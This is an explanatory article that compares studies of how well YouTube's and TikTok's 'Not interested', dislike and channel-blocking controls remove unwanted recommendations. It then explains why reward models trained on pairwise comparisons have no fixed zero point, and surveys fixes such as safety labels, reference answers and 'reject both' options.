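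The objection about topics is partly fair. One of Mozilla's examples pairs two Fox News clips of the presenter Tucker Carlson, one about Justin Trudeau and the other about transgender people. A viewer who rejects the clip about Trudeau hasn't clearly asked to see less of Carlson. But YouTube's help pages also say that "Not interested" helps determine what to avoid recommending, and viewers would expect that to cover more than the video they just rejected.

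The reply also doesn't explain failures to block a channel. In the placebo group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to 0.1%, although its label implies zero. Some participants may have watched the channel again, which could have cancelled their request, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

### Automated accounts with one topic to remove

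Liu and colleagues used automated accounts instead of real users to get more control. In August 2022 they ran 139 such accounts on YouTube, each assigned to one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the American political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic and then carried out one strategy 40 times. The researchers recorded the account's top ten recommendations, on the homepage and beside a video, before and after each phase.

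The accounts that pressed "Not interested" looked on the homepage for videos from the topic's channels, pressed the button on the first one they found, and refreshed the page. If they found none, they refreshed the page anyway. Accounts using different strategies had watched the same sets of videos, so the accounts whose strategy was only to refresh the page provide a comparison.

The table shows the average share of homepage recommendations that were on the unwanted topic. The last column is the average of the topics' relative changes, so it can differ a little from the relative change between the two averages.

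| Strategy, repeated 40 times | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the page | 26% | 34% | +32% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 30% | 20% | −30% |
| Watch politically neutral news | 26% | 16% | −38% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18% | −49% |
| Delete from watch history | 26.5% | 7% | −77% |
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% |

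"Not interested" clearly worked best. Its effect looks slightly larger when compared with the accounts that only refreshed the page, since 3.5% is 90% below 34%. Each row covers about 200 recommendations from 20 accounts, so small differences between strategies mean little, but "Not interested" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. Its effect was weakest on the political left, where the share fell from 28% to 10%.

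The 77% for deleting videos is less impressive than it looks, because each account deleted all 40 videos it had watched, which erased all the evidence YouTube had of its interest. Afterward, an average of 7% of the videos on the accounts' homepages were on the topic, the same as before they watched anything. Most people who want to remove a topic can't do this without losing much of their history.

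"Don't recommend channel" worked roughly as its name suggests. After the 40 actions, at most 2% of homepage recommendations came from channels the account had blocked, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. After "Not interested", none came from channels where the account had used the button, and at most 10% came from other channels on the same topic. YouTube's controls can therefore reduce recommendations on a whole topic, even though Hernandez said they don't filter topics out entirely.

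None of the strategies had a significant effect on the videos that YouTube recommends beside the one that is playing. The average share of these recommendations on the topic was 30% before "Not interested" was used and 31% after. According to the help pages, this is because these recommendations depend mainly on what someone is currently watching, while the homepage relies mainly on their watch history. Mozilla also found that feedback had more effect on the homepage.

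This isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers always measured these recommendations beside the same video from the unwanted topic, and a viewer who chooses to watch a political video may well want another one next. Liu and colleagues advise viewers who don't want more to stop watching the topic altogether, because pressing buttons won't help while they are watching it.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

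Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came closer to testing two copies of the same user on a live platform. They built up the viewing history of one TikTok account, recorded the data its app sent to TikTok, and replayed the same history from new accounts. The clones' feeds then had about the same share of videos on the topic as the original's. The feeds weren't identical, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

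The researchers used three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. To create an interest, they had an account search for its topic, watch 25 of the results, and then go through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. By then cooking made up 44.5% of one feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. A language model labeled each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and other text. Its labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time but missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking are probably somewhat higher.

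In the first experiment on negative feedback, six clones of a cooking account each went through another 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not interested".

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skip | 64 | 16% |
| Watch, then press "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

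Because TikTok's feed is partly random, the researchers used a two-proportion test to check whether the difference between 64 and 19 could be due to chance. The test starts by assuming that skipping and pressing the button have the same effect. The best estimate of the share in both cases is then

p = (64 + 19) / (400 + 400) = 0.104

The test divides the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that would occur by chance:

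z = (0.16 − 0.0475) / √(p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.1125 / 0.0216 ≈ 5.2

A *z* above 2.58 is significant at the 99% level. If the assumption were true, a *z* of 5.2 or more in either direction would occur about once in 5 million experiments.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the formula treats the 400 videos as independent. They came from only two accounts, and a few cooking videos early in a feed can lead to more later. If the 400 videos were only as informative as 100 independent ones, *z* would be about 2.6 and the result would barely pass. Repeated runs provide more convincing evidence. The researchers ran the comparison five more times for each topic with fresh accounts, and "Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in three runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other five runs, skipping did about as well.

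The only difference between the accounts that just watched the cooking videos and those that also pressed the button was the button press, so the cleanest estimate of its effect is the fall from 30.5% to 4.75%, a drop of 84%. As in Google's simulation, the complaint had to outweigh a full watch. The drop took only about ten complaints per account, since the two accounts that pressed the button saw 19 cooking videos between them.

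### Whether the topic comes back

Kaplan and colleagues then tested what happens when someone stops rejecting a topic. Over another 200 videos, for each topic and type of feedback, one account kept rejecting videos on the topic while its twin watched them instead. They counted a relapse when the twin received significantly more videos on the topic than the account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
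|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reports that rejected topics may return within minutes after users stop pressing the "Not Interested" button. The experiment tested this only with accounts that kept watching the videos. These accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, so when they stopped pressing the button, TikTok received the same signs of interest without the rejections. To test whether the button's effect wears off by itself, the researchers would have needed accounts that stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos.

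Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the same outlet that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a deceptive design that breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok didn't respond to a request for comment. But showing more of a topic when someone watches it without complaint can be the right response. A person who was sick of cooking videos in March may want them in June. For someone trying to stop gambling, the same flexibility is dangerous, because a single lapse could bring back the betting videos. A platform can't distinguish these cases from recent viewing alone, so to serve both people it needs a separate control for requests that should last.

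The lower number of relapses after "Not interested" may also exaggerate how well TikTok retains that feedback. An account can only watch videos on a topic if some still appear, and "Not interested" leaves fewer of them. Sports betting is already rare on TikTok, which may help explain why it returned least often. The test also misses small relapses. If 5% of the continuing account's feed is on the topic, the share in its twin's feed has to reach 12.5% to count as a relapse.

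### Why 11% and 88% can both be right

Mozilla found that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevents 11% of bad recommendations, and Liu and colleagues found that it removes 88% of a topic's recommendations from the homepage. The two studies ran within a year of each other but measured different things.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave feedback | Volunteers with their own viewing habits | Automated accounts that had watched one topic |
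| Amount of feedback | About five rejections per person, on any subject | Up to 40 presses on one topic |
| What counted as unwanted | Videos similar to a rejected one | Videos from any channel on the topic |
| Where | Homepage and sidebar | Homepage |
| Other behaviour | Anything the person liked | None |
| When | December 2021 to June 2022 | August 2022 |

Repeated pressing alone could account for most of the gap, because small effects compound. Suppose each press removes 5% of what remains of a topic. One press would hardly be noticeable, but 40 would reduce the topic by 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The real response may not follow this pattern, and the automated accounts had fewer videos to press on as the topic disappeared.

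The volunteers' other viewing could also have weakened the effect of their negative feedback. A volunteer who rejected one horror video might have watched ten others that week, and YouTube could reasonably treat those views as better evidence of what the volunteer liked. The automated accounts did nothing that conflicted with their feedback. Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect.

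The choice of where to measure also matters, because Mozilla included the sidebar, where feedback has less effect. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two tests, but neither test shows that it did.

Results for "Don't recommend channel" were much closer, at 43% and 49%. YouTube can carry out this specific instruction after one press, so repeating it on one topic adds less.

Mozilla's figures probably reflect ordinary users' experience better than the automated test does. In Liu and colleagues' survey, people who had used the buttons against unwanted videos rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" scored 4.1, deleting from the watch history 3.8, "Not interested" 3.4 and dislike 2.5. This order is close to Mozilla's, whereas the automated test ranked "Not interested" first. The automated test is more useful for estimating what a determined user could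 achieve. A platform that tests its own buttons should try a single press as well as 40, and should include accounts that keep watching some videos on the unwanted topic.

### What makes the response weak

Mozilla attributes YouTube's weak response to incentives, arguing that the company favors methods that drive engagement over listening to its users. A platform that earns money from viewing time does have a reason to keep showing videos that people complain about but watch. Incentives might also explain why TikTok puts "Not interested" behind a long press or in the share menu. But Mozilla observed recommendations, not the reasons for them, so it can't rule out that YouTube has trouble interpreting the complaints.

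The other tests count against the idea that platforms ignore complaints to protect engagement. TikTok also depends on viewing time, yet it cut cooking videos by 84% after about ten presses per account. When Google trained its retrieval model on dislikes, the number of homepage viewers fell by only 0.14%. A company might still reject a loss that small, so incentives could affect how much weight it gives complaints.

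Of the possible causes of a weak response to dislikes, training only on what people enjoy has the best direct evidence. In Google's simulation, the same type of model went from no response to a reduction of more than 60% when engineers added dislikes to its inputs and labels. This shows that the training objective can cause a weak response. It doesn't show that the objective caused the weak response Mozilla found, because outsiders don't know how YouTube trained its models in 2022 or to what extent later stages of the system compensated.

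Of the three causes, only ambiguity explains why some buttons work better than others. In Mozilla's trial, the specific instructions about channels and watch history worked much better than a dislike or "Not interested", which don't show what the person objected to. Repetition reduces the ambiguity. Someone who rejects one video about religion could be objecting to the presenter, the length or the subject, but if they reject several from different channels, the subject is the obvious explanation. This may be why "Not interested" did so well for accounts that pressed it repeatedly.

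Viewers who select "Not interested" don't always dislike the video. On televisions, they can give a reason for the choice, and according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, one option is that they have already watched the video. A system that responded by recommending fewer similar videos could withhold ones they would enjoy.

### New controls in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has since changed its controls in ways that address this ambiguity. *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (Android Authority, 2025) describes a December 2025 test that merged "Dislike" with "Not interested" on Shorts, YouTube's short videos, and moved the combined button into a menu. In June 2026 YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button on Shorts, explaining that a dislike could mean anything from poor audio to "not my cup of tea". It said it would rely on "Not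 interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead. PPC Land reports that YouTube now asks viewers who choose "Not interested" on a Short for specific reasons, and that longer videos keep the dislike button.

Each complaint should now be easier to interpret, but YouTube may receive fewer of them because the remaining options are in a three-dot menu. In Ofcom's trial with children, 29% used a visible dislike button, while only 5% used "Not interested" in a menu. YouTube says its experiments made it easier for people to give specific feedback, but the announcement doesn't give the experiments' size or duration.

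Another change lets people ask for what they want in advance. Liu and colleagues had criticized YouTube's buttons for working only after an unwanted video has appeared. In September 2026, YouTube announced Custom Feeds, which viewers create by describing an interest, mood or routine in their own words (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). A viewer can have three feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feeds are available only in English to signed-in viewers in the US, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use.

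Custom Feeds are separate from the ordinary homepage, so someone who wants pranks off the homepage presumably still needs the older buttons. They also expire, so they are a poor way to block a topic permanently. The results from Mozilla and from Liu and colleagues predate all these changes, and nobody can repeat their tests of the dislike button on Shorts. Cloned accounts would suit tests of the new options, because researchers could reject the same video from each clone for a different reason and compare what disappears from each feed.

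## What pairwise comparisons teach a reward model about bad answers

Reward models avoid the training fault that can make recommenders respond weakly to dislikes, because the Bradley–Terry loss pushes down the score of the rejected answer in every comparison. But a comparison records only that one answer was worse than another. A reward model can predict every comparison correctly and still fail to identify bad answers, because its scores have no fixed zero point, the loss gradient shrinks as the score gap between two answers widens, and raters seldom see the worst answers.

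### Scores without a zero

Suppose a reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* the score *r*(*x*, *y*). Now add to each score an amount *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt, the new gap is

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so adding the same *c*(*x*) to both doesn't change it. More comparisons can't determine *c*(*x*), because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describe the ambiguity as a well-known property of this family of preference models.

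Here is an invented example in which a positive true value means that an answer is acceptable.

| Prompt | True values of two answers | Gap | Chance that raters pick the better one | Scores that fit the comparisons perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 3 and 1 |
| How much of a medicine to take | −5 and −7 | 2 | 0.88 | 3 and 1 |

Raters might compare two good answers about bread, then two answers about a medicine that both recommend a dangerous dose. If one answer in each pair is slightly better, the raters' choices look the same for both pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a reward model that adds 8 to both medicine scores has the same loss as one that scores them correctly. A chatbot that accepts any answer scoring above 0 would then accept either dangerous answer. Subtracting 8 from both bread scores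 would also leave the loss unchanged, but the chatbot would reject both good answers.

In practice, *c*(*x*) can't vary so freely from prompt to prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that a single network has to score all prompts and answers. If the network learns from one prompt that invented facts make an answer worse, it will probably lower the scores of such answers on other prompts too. This can put scores for different prompts on a roughly common scale, but the loss doesn't require it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a calibration step before they use reward scores to block unsafe answers.

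### Little pressure to separate bad from worse

The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. When the gap reaches 5, this magnitude is only 0.0067. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same factor in its gradient.

Suppose raters prefer a helpful answer to a vague one, and the same helpful answer to a dangerous one. Once the helpful answer scores 5 points higher than each of the others, increasing its lead over the dangerous answer to 10 would lower the loss by only 0.0067, about a hundredth of the drop from a tie to a lead of 5. The model can therefore finish training with nearly the same score for the vague answer and the dangerous one.

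The comparisons themselves contain little information about such large gaps, so this isn't a mistake in the formula. An answer with a lead of 5 should win 99.3% of the time, and one with a lead of 10 should win 99.995%. In 1,000 comparisons, we would expect about seven upsets in the first case and none in the second. A developer with only a few comparisons of each pair can't tell these cases apart. By the measure used earlier for likes and dislikes, another win for an answer with a lead of 5 provides only 0.01 bits of information.

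Comparing the vague answer directly with the dangerous one would be much more informative. Fading also affects the top of the scale, since comparing excellent answers only with poor ones doesn't show which excellent answer is best. It harms judgements of bad answers more if those answers are mostly compared with much better ones and seldom with each other.

### The bad answers that raters never see

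Developers often collect comparisons by sampling answers from the model they are about to train, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO. A fairly well-behaved model rarely writes terrible answers, so raters rarely see them.

Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 100,000 comparisons has 200,000 answers, so about 20 would be dangerous. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the expected number of pairs with two dangerous answers would be 0.001. Dangerous answers tend to cluster on certain prompts, so the real number would be higher, but the reward model would still have very few chances to learn which of two dangerous answers is worse.

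The better a model becomes, the less evidence of this kind it produces. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds and collected new answers in each. On their evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. If each answer in a pair were harmful independently of the other, the share of pairs with two harmful answers would have fallen from 28% to 0.06%. Most of the safety prompts from public datasets stopped provoking harmful answers as training went on. From the second round, the researchers red-teamed the model, attacking it themselves to find prompts that still did.

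Gaps in coverage matter because reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers unlike those the raters saw. To limit this, developers usually penalize the policy for departing from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. But the policy can still move far enough to produce a new kind of bad answer, which the reward model can score only by extrapolating from the answers the raters saw.

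### When the missing zero matters

Whether the arbitrary amount *c*(*x*) does any harm depends on how developers use the scores.

| Use of the scores | Effect of *c*(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | None |
| The best policy under a penalty for leaving the starting model | None |
| Training on scores minus their average for the prompt | None |
| Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm | None on the ideal result, but it can disturb training |
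| Filtering a dataset that covers many prompts | Changes which answers stay |
| Declining to answer when no candidate is good enough | Changes when the system declines |

The second row follows from the formula for the best policy. Let π₀ be the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β)

where the sum covers every possible answer *y*′. Adding *c*(*x*) to the scores multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(*c*(*x*)/β) and multiplies *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, so the two cancel.

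With β = 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the better answer ends up with a probability of 0.88 on both the bread prompt and the medicine prompt. The medicine result is alarming, but it happens because the policy had only dangerous answers to choose from, not because of the missing zero. If a refusal were added as a third answer, with a true value of −1 and the same starting probability as the other two, it would end up with a probability of 0.98. Comparisons between refusals and dangerous answers can therefore teach a model to refuse, without any absolute judgements.

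Some newer algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and subtract the average score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives the algebra for a shared offset:

(rᵢ + c) − (r̄ + c) = rᵢ − r̄

Here *r̄* is the average score. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, *c* still has no effect, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their spread.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) shows that PPO can produce different results from two reward models that contain the same information about preferences. Adding an equal bonus *c*(*x*) to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the exact gradient, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. But PPO works from a sample of answers and trains another network to predict the expected reward for each prompt. That network has to learn *c*(*x*) as well, and its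 errors affect the updates. The paper's alternative samples two answers per prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. It achieved a better trade-off than PPO between raising the reward and staying close to the starting model.

A filter doesn't have this protection. If it accepts answers that score above a threshold *t*, then

r(x, y) + c(x) > t is the same as r(x, y) > t − c(x)

so each prompt has its own threshold, which nobody chose. Comparing answers to two different prompts depends in the same way on the difference between their values of *c*.

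### How comparable the scores are in practice

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters for filtering. The study used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%.

The answers the models kept had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for perfect selection. Nearly all of the gap to perfect selection came from keeping too many answers to some prompts and too few to others. Fixing that would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order of answers within each prompt as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06.

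The differences between prompts were useful, though. Subtracting each model's average score for 12 other answers to the same prompt removed these differences and made all six models select worse answers. The selected answers were 0.15 to 0.33 points worse for the three models trained only on comparisons, and 0.07 to 0.15 points worse for the three trained on ratings. So a model trained only on comparisons can still learn something about which prompts have good answers, as we would expect from a single network that scores everything.

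Using a fixed score as a threshold is less safe. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 may contain better answers, but another problem is that differences between prompts made up an estimated 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, whereas the human ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt beyond what chance would produce. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank also varied from prompt to prompt.

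Standard accuracy tests can't detect this problem because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical small models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. In the larger size, the model without this information ordered pairs slightly more accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when the models were used to filter answers across prompts, the answers kept by that model had an average rating 0.12 points lower. A developer who wants to filter data should therefore test the filter itself.

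### Safe and unsafe labels

One way to fix the zero is to ask raters about each answer by itself. In Safe RLHF, raters label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and the labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For each pair, its loss is

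loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

*C*₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and *C*₂ the cost of the other. Each *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison. Dai and colleagues interpret each of the others as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of 0, on the border between safe and unsafe.

These label terms differ between the two versions of the medicine example. With the correct costs of 5 and 7 for the dangerous answers, they add up to 0.008. Costs of −3 and −1 have the same gap but would mark the answers as safe, and the label terms would add up to 4.36.

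The policy then learns to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Training increases the weight on cost when the average is above the limit and reduces it when the average is below. The cost scale needs a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to every cost would change which policies satisfy the limit.

Over the three rounds, the cost models classified 85% to 96% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and picked the more harmful of two answers 74% to 76% of the time. The final policy was both safer and more helpful than the original, according to human raters. The fall in harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% also reflects the red-teaming and the separate treatment of helpfulness, so the labels deserve only part of the credit. Two comparisons come closer to isolating what they add:

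- Fixed weights on reward and cost, which don't need a zero, gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness at all seven settings.
- A cost signal from a safety classifier alone improved harmlessness much less than the combination of labels and comparisons.

The second result makes sense because the label terms also weaken. Once an unsafe answer has a cost of 5, its label does almost nothing to raise that cost further, so the model learns from labels where harm begins but little about how severe it is.

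Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispute the value of comparisons. They argue that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels and push a safe answer's cost above 0, because *k* answers produce *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels. Their example uses five answers, which produce ten comparisons and five labels.

The conflict between ranking answers and labeling their safety is smaller than claimed. Costs of −3, −2 and −1 rank three safe answers and keep all of them below 0. Dai and colleagues' published loss also includes both answers' safety labels in every pair, so five answers supply ten comparison terms and 20 label terms. Problems can still arise if raters contradict each other or the network can't fit all the comparisons and labels at once.

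Pandit and colleagues show that an actual Safe RLHF cost model makes such mistakes. It judged a harmless reply about lock-picking to be unsafe, which they attribute to its reliance on alarming keywords. Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels and agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. But they also changed the training data and how the policy responds to costs, so we can't tell from these results whether dropping the pairwise comparisons helped.

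A cost model needs labels, or something equivalent, to give a cost of 0 a meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats answers with a cost above 0 as harmful, but describes training its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss and omitting additional terms. If only comparisons remain, the training does not connect 0 to harm, so a guarantee about costs does not ensure that answers are harmless.

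### Reference answers as a baseline

Another repair is to measure each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − r(x, reference)

The unknown *c*(*x*) cancels, and 0 now means "as good as the reference". *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a version of this in which the reward is the predicted chance that an answer beats a known correct one. The differences in reward between bad answers then become small again, because their chances of winning are all close to 0. An answer with a 1% chance of winning and a much worse one with a 0.1% chance differ in reward by less than 0.01.

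The meaning of a score of 0 depends on the reference. If the reference for the medicine question is dangerous, a slightly less dangerous answer will score above 0. This probably explains why subtracting reference scores made the filters worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment. The references came from two small language models, and nobody had checked their quality. When a prompt is hard, the references are likely to be poor too, so subtracting their scores hides that all the answers are bad. The adjusted filters took fewer answers from the prompts with the best answers and more from those with the worst. Reference answers that people have approved might work better, but the experiment didn't test any.

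### Ties and "neither is good enough"

Raters often have to pick a winner even when they see no real difference between two answers. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that this can make the reward model seriously misjudge how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A tie option helps the model estimate the strength of a preference, but it doesn't establish a point separating good answers from bad ones, because two answers can tie whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

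An option to reject both answers does supply one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as a third choice with a score of exactly 0. For answers with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂,

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The chance is 4% for the bread answers, with values of 3 and 1, and 99% for the medicine answers, with values of −5 and −7. The two prompts looked identical when raters had to choose a winner, but now they produce opposite labels.

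In this method, a score of zero marks the standard that people apply to a particular prompt. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, so if an answer to each scores 2, both exceed the standard for their prompt by the same amount but may not be equally good.

Rho and Lee used their method to reduce a risk of best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. On a hard prompt, all the answers may be bad, and a larger *N* gives the reward model more chances to overrate one of them. In a test with a small model that wrote positive film reviews, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable answers when *N* was 1 and 210 when *N* was 32.

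To prevent this, they raise the threshold as *N* grows. Suppose 95% of single answers to hard prompts score below 0. The chance that all 32 answers score below 0 is only 19%, so the threshold has to rise until the best of 32 falls below it as often as a single answer falls below 0. With higher thresholds and up to two batches of 16 answers, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63. The average true quality of the answers fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the published precision figures imply that the system also accepted about a third fewer good answers.

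The researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of real raters and generated its choices from the same formula that the reward model assumes. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a zero when raters follow that formula, but real raters may not follow it.

Developers sometimes have raters' judgments that both responses are bad but discard them. According to Rho and Lee, the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark "Neither response is valid", but its creators removed those examples before training.

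Balancing the data can also make 0 the wrong cutoff for acceptable answers. Suppose raters reject both answers 5% of the time and choose each answer 47.5% of the time. If a developer resamples the data to make the three outcomes equally common, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every answer's score will fall by 2.25. Many acceptable answers would then score below 0.

A newer method uses two boundaries. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a model that predicts both an answer's average value *r* and how much people disagree about it, *s*. Comparisons alone can't determine either the zero or the scale, because multiplying every *r* and *s* by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels that place each answer in one of three groups, roughly bad, normal and good. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the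 boundaries between the groups, then

P(above τ₁) = Φ((r − τ₁)/s)

P(above τ₂) = Φ((r − τ₂)/s)

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Two equations are enough to find the two unknowns. With boundaries at −1 and 1, an answer that 84% of people place above the lower one and 16% above the upper one has an *r* of 0 and an *s* of 1. The method beat the alternatives on four datasets in which raters often disagreed, and it also improved the language models trained with it.

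In these experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, and the researchers set the boundaries at fixed percentiles of the scores. "Bad" therefore means scoring near the bottom of that dataset, which might contain no harmful answers or a great many. If the labels come from a reward model trained only on comparisons, they also reflect arbitrary differences between its scores for different prompts. To learn which answers are unacceptable, a developer still needs a person or a trustworthy judge to set the boundary.

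## Whether reward models judge bad answers less sharply than good ones

Gaps in the training comparisons could make reward models worse at judging bad answers, but only tests of finished models can show whether they do. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question, and concluded that the models are more sensitive to differences among high-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones. Most of their results could have other explanations, such as the large number of meaningless tokens in the test.

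### Scoring a whole vocabulary

The researchers chose nine models from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and added the best model with two billion parameters. All ten started from language models in Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

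The table shows the results for two models from the same developer. The last two rows come from the published averages and variances.

| | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4.56 ("LOVE") | 3.36 ("freedom") |
| Average score | −5.28 | −6.78 |
| Lowest score | −9.63 ("raping") | −11.43 (".assertFalse", a piece of code) |
| Highest score, in standard deviations above the average | 7.0 | 6.3 |
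| Lowest score, in standard deviations below the average | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The scores stretch about twice as far above the average as below it. Christian and colleagues measured this lopsidedness with

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Skewness is positive when the longer tail of scores is at the top, because cubing each score's distance from the mean gives the most distant scores the most weight. It was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76.

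A second measure uses the AFINN list, which rates the emotional value of words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each reward model, the researchers fitted one straight line to the scores of the positive words and another to the scores of the negative words. The slope is how much the score rises per point of sentiment, so a steeper slope means the model separates those words more.

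| Question | Words with the steeper slope, on average | Models that showed this |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

For the "greatest" question, the difference between the slopes was statistically significant (t = 2.6). The test assumes the ten models are independent, but three came from one developer and three from another, so it somewhat overstates the evidence.

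Christian and colleagues compare the reversal with the finding that people pay more attention to advantages when choosing between two holidays, and more to drawbacks when deciding which one to cancel. They worry that asking raters which answer is better, rather than which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to the harmful answers that training is supposed to prevent.

### Other explanations for the asymmetry

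The skewness depends heavily on which answers the researchers scored. Almost no token in the vocabulary is a sensible answer to the question. If a perfect judge gave a score of 1 to the 2% of tokens that were good answers and 0 to the rest, the skewness would be 6.9, far higher than for any of the ten models.

With full answers, the skew can go the other way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and reports skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. We would expect this if a competent language model writes mostly acceptable answers and a few bad ones. Skewness is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model distinguishes bad answers from each other.

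The framing reversal also suggests a benign explanation for the slopes. A reward model scores how well a word answers the question, and "murder" is a bad answer when the question asks for the greatest thing ever but a good one when it asks for the worst. Raters would have little reason to prefer "theft" to "murder" as the greatest thing ever. On average, the models distinguished more sharply between words when those words were plausible answers. This looks more like sensitivity to the question than an inability to tell bad things apart, although only half the models showed the reversal.

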